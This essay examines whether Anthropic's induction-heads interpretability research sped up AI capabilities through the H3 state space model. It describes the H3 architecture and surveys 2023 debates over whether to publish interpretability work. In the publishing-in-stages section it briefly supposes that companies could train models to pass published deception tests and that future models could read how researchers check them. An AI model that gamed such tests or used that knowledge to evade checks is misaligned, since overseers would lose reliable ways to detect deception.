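# Did Anthropic's induction-heads research speed up AI capabilities? The case of the H3 model

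## Induction heads and what Anthropic found in 2022

In March 2022 the AI company Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues), a study of the parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. The motive was AI safety. That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues published *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, which used tasks drawn from that study to design H3, a language model that replaces most attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. Did the safety research speed up AI capabilities, and if so by how much?

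A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong presented H3 as a real case of safety work helping capabilities, and commenters disputed how much it showed. The dispute depends on the distinction between two ideas. A capability externality is a gain in what AI systems can do that results from research done for another purpose, such as safety. A counterfactual contribution is the difference a piece of work made compared with what would have happened without it. Research can produce an externality but make only a small counterfactual contribution, for instance if another group would have reached the same design a few months later by another route. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a rocket interpretability analogy* applied the stricter standard in doubting that anyone had yet used interpretability to make a "major counterfactual contribution to capabilities".

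### Attention and its cheaper rival

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the dominant design, the work of carrying information from one token to another falls to attention heads, several to a layer. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

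$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

A token's key determines whether the head picks that token, and its value determines what the head copies from it. The mechanism that Anthropic found depends on the head computing these separately.

These comparisons take a lot of computation, and their number grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons per head, and a text of 2,000 tokens requires about 2 million.

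A state space model (SSM) makes no such comparisons. It carries the past in a state of fixed size, $x$, and updates that state by a linear rule as each input $u$ arrives:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Training sets the four matrices. The model needs only its current state to produce the next output $y$, however long the text is, and training compute grows almost in proportion to the text's length. But the model cannot recover anything the state did not keep.

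In 2022, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on the same 50 billion tokens of web text and compared their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The transformer scored 20.6, better than two existing state space designs, S4D (24.9) and Gated State Spaces (24.0).

### The two-head circuit

An induction head is an attention head that, having seen A followed by B, predicts B when A appears again. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, first described it in toy transformers that had two layers and contained nothing but attention. It works with the help of another head in an earlier layer. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ..." and treat each word as one token:

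1. The earlier head attends from each token to the one just before it, and writes that token's identity into the current position. The position holding "sat" now also carries the information that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head forms a query for "cat". Its keys encode what came before each token, so the query matches the position holding "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward and raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

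With "sat" in place, the same steps bring up "on", and so on through the sentence.

An induction head needs more than one layer because an attention head scores a pair of positions using only what those two positions contain. Whether "cat" came just before "sat" depends on a third position, so a head in an earlier layer has to copy that information to the position of "sat".

The rule also works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues showed that it works on repeated strings of random tokens, where memorised facts about English could not help. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that this "looks a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm" than like memorisation.

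Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) later tested the first step in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on associative recall, a test in which a model sees key–value pairs and must return the value belonging to a queried key. Corrupting the key in the input made the models answer incorrectly. Restoring the internal state at the value's position, just before the second layer, almost completely recovered the correct answer, while restoring it at the key or the query had almost no effect. This showed that the information about the key was already stored at the value's position by that stage, as the account above requires.

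Nobody could identify such a circuit from a large model's weights, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. An induction head must show both prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching means the head attends to earlier tokens that came right after a copy of the current token. Copying means the head's output makes the model more likely to predict the attended token next.

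### Following 34 models through training

Anthropic's researchers hypothesized that induction heads do much more than copy text, and that they might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning here means the improvement in prediction that comes from having more text to go on.

Researchers often measure in-context learning by putting a few worked examples of a task in the prompt and checking whether the model can do the next one. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure: the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Loss is the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, so a more negative score means the extra 450 tokens helped the model more.

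Anthropic's researchers followed 34 transformers through training. The small models had one to six layers. Some used only attention, while others also had the usual MLP layers, which process each token separately. The full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly. Before the change, loss was less than 0.15 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) lower at token 500 than at token 50. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, so the typical probability on the correct token was roughly one and a half times as high at the later position. The gap stayed at about that size for the rest of training, in both the tiny models and the largest one.

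"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" called this the phase change and placed it between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, 1–2% of the way through training for a large model. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. After the phase change, models were better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name had already appeared. They were worse at completing "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and an induction head would predict it again.

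The shared timing is weak evidence on its own, as "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges. The phase change may be when a network first starts combining heads across layers, with induction heads only the most visible result. Anthropic also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so it could match the timing only roughly.

The stronger evidence came from ablation, which means removing one head from a trained model and measuring what gets worse. The team ran more than 50,000 ablations. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The team ran no ablations on the full-scale models, because of the cost.

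"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models. Some of the evidence for large models came from striking examples, but these covered only a handful of heads. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also matched words across English, French and German sentences.

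The paper includes replications by two outside researchers. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety lab, replaced the earlier head in a two-layer model with a rule that always attends exactly one token back, which undid 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. A simple stand-in for the induction head undid only about 65%, so the textbook description leaves out a good part of what that head contributed.

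### The smeared-key experiment

Olsson and colleagues also tried changing the architecture. If induction heads drive the phase change, then making them easier to build should make it come sooner, and should produce it in one-layer models, which otherwise never have one. The obstacle in a one-layer model is that a key contains nothing about the previous token. So they mixed some in:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k_{j-1}^h$$

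Here $k_j^h$ is the key that head $h$ computes for token $j$, and $\alpha^h$ is a single number learned for that head. The function $\sigma$ maps $\alpha^h$ to a value between 0 and 1. When that value is near 1, the head keeps its ordinary key. When it is near 0, the key at "sat" becomes the key of "cat", while the value at "sat" is still "sat". A query for "cat" then matches the key at "sat" directly, so one head does what would otherwise take two.

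As predicted, one-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than their controls. Ordinary one-layer models trained in the same way did not go through it. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" concludes only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. It warns against drawing strong conclusions about large models from this result, because other mechanisms could also contribute or take over later in training.

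This experiment is the most relevant one to the question of capabilities. A small architectural change, made to test a hypothesis, gave shallow models an ability they had lacked. H3 also shifts its keys along the sequence.

### What the work was for

Both Anthropic papers are in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out what computation a trained network performs by studying its internal parts. Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would explain current safety problems and perhaps reveal problems in models that no one had built yet.

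Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads partly because abilities that appear abruptly are hard to prepare for, and this abrupt change was small enough to examine closely. They also noted that in-context learning lets a model's behaviour change during use, without further training. Some safety researchers feared that it might conceal mesa-optimisation, a hypothesised process in which a network develops its own optimiser, but the team reported no sign of this. They presented smeared keys as a probe and did not suggest using them in products.

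### Later tests of the hypothesis

The claim about large models has not held up well, at least as most people would understand it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. A function vector head outputs a compact code for the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding that code to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

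The two kinds of head are mostly distinct, but a head that scores high on one measure tends to score fairly high on the other, so earlier ablations of "induction heads" also removed some function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks (those taught by examples in the prompt) about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy severely. On the 2022 token-loss score, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrank with scale. Much of the apparent contradiction came from using different measures of in-context learning.

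Many function vector heads started out as induction heads early in training and changed later, so perhaps induction is a stepping stone. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a billion-parameter model with the loss switched off wherever an induction head could have supplied the answer, which was 31.7% of all tokens. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below an ordinary model's, and the phase change disappeared. Yet on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, compared with the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, it did better than the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. Some weak induction heads remained, so the stepping stone is not ruled out, but the phase change looks unnecessary. Şahin and colleagues also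 found that the token-loss score mostly measures copying.

The narrower findings have held up better. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a minimal transformer to 19 quantities and found that the three that make up an induction head drove the fall in loss. Results in real models are less consistent. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head hurt performance on a copying test in three small open models but had little or no clear effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block beside it could do as much harm or more.

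In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split as Yin and Steinhardt in models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. Function vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss score. Models that gained depth by duplicating layers during training, or by running the same layers twice, relied more on induction heads for both. How much a transformer relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how it is built, so a single answer is unlikely to cover all transformers.

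Nobody had these results in December 2022. Fu and colleagues explained why their test tasks mattered for language by citing the 2022 argument that the abilities involved account for most of in-context learning.

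## What the H3 model took from the induction-heads paper

By 2022 SSMs did well on audio and time series but trailed transformers on language. Dan Fu and colleagues considered two explanations. Attention might have an ability that SSMs lacked, or transformers might be ahead only because companies had spent years tuning them and building chips for them. Training large models of each kind would help settle the question, but a university lab could not afford to do that often. Fu said in Arize AI's podcast interview *Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3) and Language Modeling with State Space Models* that the team therefore developed toy tasks that run in minutes on an ordinary computer.

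### Two tasks that state space models failed

Both tasks use a small invented language. In the induction head task, a special marker appears partway through a string of 30 tokens and again at the end. The model must output the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, a string such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" pairs letters with numbers and ends on one of the letters. The model must give that letter's number, here 2. The pairings change from string to string, so memorising them in training does not help. Fu gave the everyday example of a sentence that opens with "President Obama" and ends with "met Michelle", where the next word should be "Obama".

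The induction head task is easier than its name suggests, because a model can solve it by detecting one special marker, while a real induction head works for any repeated token. Associative recall is closer to what a real induction head does, because any of the letters can appear at the end.

Fu and colleagues trained small two-layer models on 5,000 examples of each task and tested them on 500 others. These are the percentages they got right:

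| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On the induction head task, Gated State Spaces (GSS) did barely better than guessing. S4D and GSS scored higher on associative recall, at 86% and 78%, but those strings had only 20 tokens and 10 different symbols. On a harder version with 40 tokens and 20 symbols, S4D scored 20.1%, GSS 27.1% and H3 99.1%, according to *H3*, a post by Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) on their lab's blog.

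Fu and colleagues inferred from these failures that SSMs, unlike attention, could not remember a token that comes after a particular event or compare tokens across the text. They designed the H3 layer to give SSMs both abilities, so its near-perfect scores on the toy tasks are no surprise. The real test was whether it would also predict ordinary text better.

### How the H3 layer works

Like an attention head, an H3 layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It then combines them without comparing every pair of tokens:

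$$\mathbf{Q} \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(\mathbf{K}) \odot \mathbf{V}\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Multiplying by zero blocks a number and multiplying by one lets it through, so each $\odot$ can work as a gate.

The shift SSM is a short memory. Its matrix $A$ moves every entry of the state down one place as a new input arrives, so the state holds the last few inputs in order: $x_i = [u_i, u_{i-1}, \dots, u_{i-m+1}]$. The matrix $C$ determines how much each of these inputs contributes to the output. If $C$ picks out only the second entry, the output at each token is the previous token's key.

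The diagonal SSM provides long-term memory. Its matrix $A$ has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, so each step multiplies each number in the state by a fixed factor and adds the new input. If the factor is 1, the number is a running total in which earlier inputs never fade.

An SSM on its own applies the same linear rule to every token, so it cannot make storing a 2 depend on whether an "a" came just before it. H3 creates that dependence by multiplying the shifted key by the value.

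Fu and colleagues proved that a single layer can solve associative recall by choosing its weights by hand. They gave each of four keys its own head. The table follows the head for "a" through the example, with each value written as a plain number for simplicity:

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
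| Shifted key: was the last token "a"? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted key × value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Query: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

1. At the first "a", the query is 1 but the memory is still empty, so the head outputs nothing.
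2. At "2", the shifted key is 1 because the previous token was "a". The gate opens and 2 enters the memory.
3. At "c", "4", "b", "3", "d" and "1", the shifted key is 0. Nothing more enters, and the memory goes on holding 2. The query is also 0, so nothing comes out.
4. At the last "a", the query is 1 and the head outputs 2.

The heads for "b", "c" and "d" have stored 3, 4 and 1 in the same way. Their queries are 0 at the final "a", so they output nothing and the layer outputs 2. In the original proof, each value is a two-digit binary code, which can still be decoded if the same pair appears twice and the total doubles.

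The proof shows that an H3 layer can solve the task, though a trained layer may do it differently. It also shows how H3 differs from an attention head, which keeps every earlier key and value and picks among them only when the query arrives. H3 has to sort each value into the right part of a fixed-size memory as it comes in, and in this construction every additional key needs another head. In later tests, H3 did poorly when there was more to recall.

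### How much the design helped on real text

Fu and colleagues then replaced attention with H3 layers in the 125-million-parameter language model. Its perplexity on web text was 21.0, which was 3.0 points better than GSS, 3.9 better than S4D, and 0.4 worse than the transformer's 20.6. A layer built to pass two toy tests had closed most of the gap between these earlier models and the transformer, which is good evidence that the tests measure something language models need.

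The team also tried a hybrid model, which combines a few attention layers with many cheaper ones. They kept attention in the second and eighth of the twelve layers, and did the same with GSS:

| Perplexity at 125 million parameters | No attention | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Both hybrids beat the transformer, but H3's lead over GSS shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2, probably because two attention layers are enough to form an induction circuit and so could take over much of the recall that the H3 layers were meant to provide. The comparison covers only one model size, and a second training run might have changed a gap as small as 0.2.

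Mehta et al. (2023), in *Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces*, started from work on gated activation functions and had already found that adding attention improved their model, GSS. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that combining state space models (SSMs) with attention was not new. So a hybrid could beat the transformer by 0.8 points without the H3 layer.

This affects how much of the models' performance can be credited to the recall tasks, because every H3 model above 125 million parameters was a hybrid. The team trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and compared them with GPT-Neo, a family of open transformers trained on the same data. The hybrids had lower perplexity at all three shared sizes: 8.8 against 9.4 at 125 million parameters, 6.0 against 6.2 at 1.3 billion, and 5.4 against 5.7 at 2.7 billion.

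Another group trained GPT-Neo with its own setup, so some of the difference may not be due to architecture. In a closer comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter hybrid and a transformer of the same size on equal amounts of the Pile. The hybrid led by 0.9 points after 5 billion tokens and by 0.5 after 15 billion.

The pure H3 model did much worse on benchmarks than expected from its perplexity. Fu and colleagues trained one with 125 million parameters on 400 billion tokens of the Pile and tested it on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Without examples in the prompt, it averaged 40.4%, compared with 50.8% for GPT-Neo and 53.9% for the hybrid. On ReCoRD, where the model must fill a blank with a name from a passage, it scored 15.8% and the hybrid scored 55.0%. Much of the hybrid's performance on these tasks therefore came from its two attention layers.

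The hybrids were also faster. At 1.3 billion parameters and with 1,536-token prompts, the hybrid generated 1,240 tokens per second, 2.4 times as many as a transformer's 520. With 512-token prompts, it was about 1.5 times as fast. The gain comes mostly from the SSM layers. A hybrid with attention in two of its 24 layers makes roughly a twelfth as many comparisons as a transformer, but doubling the length of the text still quadruples the number of comparisons.

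### FlashConv, the hardware half of the paper

H3 also needed faster code. Training is faster when an SSM's rule is unrolled into one long filter and applied to the whole text at once than when the state is updated token by token. The fast Fourier transform applies the filter in a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to the text's length. But Together AI's *FlashConv* (2023) reported that standard Fourier code was still slower than attention on texts under about 2,000 tokens, the range in which most models trained. The code repeatedly moved intermediate results in and out of the GPU's main memory, and it could not use the GPU's fast matrix-multiplication circuits.

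FlashConv, the team's solution, merges the steps so that intermediate results stay in the chip's small, fast memory. It also rewrites the transform as a series of small matrix multiplications. With both changes, the convolution became faster than attention at about 512 tokens. For texts too long to fit on the chip, FlashConv processes one chunk at a time and carries the SSM's state over to the next.

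FlashConv speeds up any SSM. On a benchmark of long sequences, it doubled the speed of S4, an earlier SSM from the same lab. It extends FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention that Dao, Fu and others had published earlier in 2022, and owes nothing to research on induction heads. Together AI called FlashConv critical to developing and testing H3, so a good part of what made the 2.7-billion-parameter model possible was ordinary engineering.

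### What came from Anthropic and what did not

Fu and colleagues wrote that studies of the mechanisms inside transformers had "informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages", citing the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They said the 2022 induction-heads paper inspired their toy tasks, and the blog post gave the same account.

Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper mainly gave Fu and colleagues a reason to care about these tasks. Most toy tests a lab could invent would reveal little about language. Fu and colleagues justified theirs with the paper's claim about in-context learning, but left out how tentative that claim was for large models.

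Fu and colleagues also borrowed an explanation of how attention solves associative recall. In an appendix, they sketch a two-layer attention model, "inspired by the construction of" the 2022 paper, in which the first layer copies each token forward one position and the second looks up the match. They note that the first layer's attention pattern approximates the shift matrix, so they knew that H3's shift SSM does the same job as the earlier head in an induction circuit. The appendix does not establish that they got the idea for the shift from that head.

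The rest of H3 came from elsewhere:

- Associative recall is older than the work on induction heads. Fu and colleagues credited it to a 2016 paper by Ba and others on recurrent networks, and researchers had used versions of it since at least 2014.
- The overall form comes from linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention that Katharopoulos and colleagues published in 2020. It replaces the comparison of every pair of tokens with a running total of keys multiplied by values, which each query then reads. H3 replaces the running total with the diagonal SSM and passes the keys through the shift SSM first.
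- The diagonal SSM comes from S4D, a simplified S4, and from HiPPO, a method for compressing a long history into a fixed-size state. Both came out of earlier work in which some of the H3 team took part.

The shift was H3's main addition to linear attention, and the blog post called the shift SSM critical for comparing tokens across the sequence. But the paper includes no language model without the shift, so it doesn't show how many of the 3 points the shift accounts for.

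Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford lab behind H3, later recalled turning to associative recall to find out what properties a language model needs, and then designing H3. When asked on the podcast what was new, Dao mentioned attention, the gates in older recurrent networks and parallel work at Google. Neither he nor Fu named the Anthropic paper, though speakers in an informal interview may not credit every source. The written record supports the view that Anthropic's work had a real but limited influence. It helped the team decide which abilities to test, but the team built the layer mostly from existing parts.

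### Shifting the keys before H3

The shift SSM closely resembles smeared keys, the change that gave Anthropic's one-layer models an induction ability. Both mix earlier keys into the current one and leave the value alone. Smeared keys are in fact a special case of what a shift SSM can compute. If $B$ writes each input into the first place of the state and $C = [\sigma, 1-\sigma, 0, \dots]$, the output is

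$$\sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\, k_{j-1}$$

which is Anthropic's formula. The shift SSM is more flexible, since it can reach back further than one token and its weights need not sum to one. The two also sit in different machinery, because smeared keys feed ordinary attention and the shift SSM feeds a fixed-size memory.

It is unclear whether H3's shift came from the experiment with smeared keys. Fu and colleagues cited the paper that contains the experiment, so they could have seen it. But they never mentioned smeared keys, and they explained the shift as a way to make the state copy its recent inputs. The two teams may have reached similar designs because they were solving the same problem, since a model that must find what followed "a" needs some way to attach "a" to the token after it.

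Other researchers had already arrived at similar components without studying induction heads. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) describes an automated search at Google that modified a transformer's program and kept the changes that lowered perplexity on a fixed training budget. After trying about 25,000 candidates, the search added a short convolution to the queries, keys and values. A short convolution is a small learned filter that mixes each token's representation with those of the few tokens before it (two in Primer's case). Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) later described H3's shift SSM as a short convolution.

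At 500 million parameters, Primer matched a standard transformer's performance using about a quarter of the training compute, although a separate change to the activation function also contributed. Primer came out in September 2021, six months before Anthropic's paper on in-context learning and fifteen months before H3.

RWKV, an open-source recurrent language model, has an even closer match, called token shift. *RWKV* (2023) gives the formula for its keys:

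$$k_t = W_k\big(\mu_k \odot x_t + (1-\mu_k) \odot x_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the representation of the current token and $\mu_k$ is a list of learned mixing weights. If all the weights are equal, this is exactly a smeared key. RWKV mixes its values the same way. RWKV Wiki, the project's own history, dates the idea to 2020, when the developer BlinkDL tried it in transformers and found that it improved them considerably. Because that history was written later, its date is less certain than Primer's. Fu and colleagues mentioned neither Primer nor RWKV.

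Interpretability research later helped explain why token shift works, but RWKV's developers had already been using it for years. *Eagle and Finch* (2024), an RWKV paper, cited Elhage and colleagues in explaining that token shift lets an induction head form within a single layer.

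## The 2023 dispute over publishing interpretability research

Before H3, some people in AI safety already worried that interpretability research might speed up AI, but they had few examples to cite. Others thought the worry was groundless, and some still thought so months after H3 came out. In May 2023 Nate Soares, who ran the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Request*, a post asking people to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He suggested they try to work out how modern AI systems function instead.

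One commenter replied that the two kinds of work cannot be fully separated, because a good interpretability tool is also a debugging tool. Another asked for a single example of a substantial advance in the state of the art that had depended decisively on transparency (interpretability) research. This commenter put the field's capability externalities at "pretty much zero" and proposed checking this by measuring a method's effects on general capabilities and on a safety goal, then comparing them.

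Someone offered Hyena as an example, a successor to H3 that might allow much longer texts if it worked as promised. The Hyena paper also cited the induction-heads paper. Hyena did not meet the challenge, which was about advances that had already happened. But the proposed check would have missed H3 too, because the gain came later and in another lab's architecture.

### Publishing by degrees

By then, people were already arguing about secrecy. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, later recalled that worries about H3 on Twitter had started a discussion between him and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher. On 21 April 2023, they asked on LessWrong, "Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?"

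They thought the research could help capabilities in three ways: by directly producing a better model, by giving someone else an idea, or by supplying tools that speed up ordinary development. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. As evidence that the research could give others ideas, they had two recent papers, presumably those on H3 and Hyena, whose teams had confirmed that Anthropic's induction-heads work was a core motivation. That confirmation is better evidence than a citation, but it doesn't show what the teams would have built without Anthropic's work.

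Hobbhahn and Chan's main claim was that the more useful interpretability research is for safety, the more useful it probably is for capabilities. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a post from July 2023, argued that models nobody understands are both harder to improve and riskier to rely on. Hobbhahn and Chan's example was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Someone who solved it could read far more of what a model computes, and might also find a way to cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten.

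If they were right, the lack of harm so far was little evidence that future interpretability research would be safe to publish, since earlier work might have been too weak to affect anything. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the impact, good or bad, so a researcher who had published five minor results without harm would have learned almost nothing about the risk of publishing a major one.

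Hobbhahn and Chan proposed that researchers release work in stages according to its risk. A finding with high potential to advance capabilities would go first to a small circle of trusted people. Safer work could go on LessWrong, then to a public preprint server, then to a conference. Each step reaches more people who care mainly about better models, and nobody can take a result back once it is out. They thought that foundational insights were the most dangerous to release, that methods for detecting something inside a model were less dangerous, and that another circuit of a familiar kind carried very little risk.

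On that scale, the induction-heads paper might have warranted caution. But to recognize this in March 2022, someone would have had to foresee that a study of copying in transformers would interest people building state space models. Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged that such effects are often hard to predict.

They also gave two reasons for secrecy that did not involve architecture. Companies might train their models to pass published tests for deception, which would make the tests worthless, and future models might read about how researchers check them.

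### How good would interpretability have to be?

Hobbhahn and Chan collected opinions from five people, who disagreed largely because they had different ideas of what success would look like. A contributor who gave only the name Richard would have published almost everything, and thought the field had many bigger worries. Stephen Casper noted that methods for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish those methods. He thought people should ask the same question about other safety work, especially training models with human feedback, which was already changing the world. He added that it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish.

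Another contributor, Lucius, expected interpretability research to be dangerous if it really succeeded. He thought it had not helped capabilities because it was still very bad. Safety, in his view, would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-2. He expected that level of understanding to bring massive improvements, because developers had found current designs mostly by guesswork and he saw little reason to think they were close to the best possible. He wanted researchers to agree on confidentiality rules before they needed them.

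Soares took a similar view of the future but was less worried about the present. A few weeks earlier, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he had guessed that the field was not close to insights that would improve capabilities significantly, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected interpretability research to produce serious capability gains before it was good enough to matter for safety, and thought it would need to become private before those gains arrived. He favoured a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private than interpretability research.

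A commenter on Soares's post had doubted that interpretability led to capability gains at all, having seen only two papers on language models where it did, both recent and from the same lab. To the commenter, most progress seemed to come from scale and from trial and error. The commenter had since found the worry more plausible after hearing the argument that trial and error gets more expensive as models do, so developers may look to interpretability for ideas. H3 fits this argument quite well, since cost also led Fu's team to its toy tasks.

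### Wache's argument from H3

Later in 2023, Magdalena Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* made H3 the centre of the discussion. She wrote that the worry about interpretability research speeding up capabilities had been mostly theoretical as far as she knew, and that H3 was a real example.

She quoted two passages as evidence. In the first, Fu and colleagues say that the induction-heads paper inspired their sketch of how attention solves associative recall. She did not quote their statement that such studies had informed H3's design, which is stronger evidence because the sketch is about attention, not H3. In the second passage, the Hyena team says its work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers, including the induction-heads paper.

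Taken literally, the second passage is a strong claim about what would have happened otherwise, but people commonly word thanks this way. The Hyena team gave the same credit to a study by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and others. Nanda worked on grokking, in which a small network abruptly goes from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. He had told Hobbhahn and Chan that he would be surprised if this work were directly useful for capabilities.

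Wache did not think the two papers would make very powerful AI arrive much sooner, and she doubted that this type of architecture would become state of the art. Still, the example made her take the risks of publishing more seriously, because it showed that understanding systems better can also make them more capable. She called capability externalities a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. She suggested that researchers might learn from how militaries share results internally, though they would not need rules as strict because no adversary was trying very hard to break in.

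But she also thought interpretability was probably crucial for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and that secrecy would do great harm because publishing drives scientific progress. In the end, she was undecided about whether publishing was worth the risk.

Wache expected little harm from H3, so H3 alone cannot support a rule against publishing most good research. Her argument also depends on the premise that later findings will matter much more. Hobbhahn and Chan held that view, and H3 left it as uncertain as before.

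### Would H3's ideas last?

Chan replied to Wache that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Other researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, and as far as he knew, none of those advances had reached the best models. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human insight. On this view, most structure that people add to a network stops being worthwhile as models grow.

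When someone asked which additions besides attention had lasted, the answer was residual connections (which add a layer's input back to its output), layer norm (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range), and better ways to tell a model where each token is. These are standard parts of large transformers, so the rare addition that lasts can matter a great deal. Chan acknowledged this, writing that because so few advances stick, people learn little from each case, but a single advance inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect.

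In 2023 that was a reasonable bet about H3's future, but Chan changed his view in 2024. It also left open how much Anthropic's work had contributed to H3's design, which would matter more if the design lasted.

### Who gains from a general finding?

Another commenter on Wache's post thought that interpretability research did more harm than good. The commenter argued that capabilities work is easier than alignment work and has more people doing it, so even a finding equally useful for both would mostly help capabilities.

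The commenter compared Anthropic's research with that of a group working on shard theory, an account of how trained systems come to have values. Anthropic had studied transformers in general, and every paper the commenter knew of that used interpretability to advance capabilities relied on that work. The shard theory group had studied only values, and it produced activation additions, a way to steer a model by adding a chosen list of numbers to its internal state while it runs. The commenter concluded that researchers should study models' values, or something else with an obvious use in alignment, and be selective about what they share.

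One reply argued that if capabilities work is "easier" because there are many ways to make progress, one more way may add almost nothing, whereas the first workable approach to alignment could be hugely valuable if nobody has one yet. H3 supports the point about capabilities to some extent, since the developers of Primer and RWKV had arrived at similar shifted keys in other ways.

But this reply does not address the number of people looking for better architectures. The more of them who read a paper, the more likely it is that one finds something useful. In the thread under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, a commenter had used the same imbalance to argue for publishing, reasoning that with so few people in interpretability and so many in capabilities, a paper that helps other interpretability researchers speeds up the smaller field by a larger proportion. Which effect is larger depends on what the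 paper contains. An account of how attention retrieves information is much more useful for designing architectures than an account of how one model represents honesty.

The same critic of broad research wanted narrower projects. One respondent defended broad research, saying it can help with problems nobody yet knows to look for. Another participant objected to judging attempts to understand whole models by how many practical fixes they had produced. The critic accepted that such understanding could help alignment a lot, but expected large capability gains to come before or alongside it.

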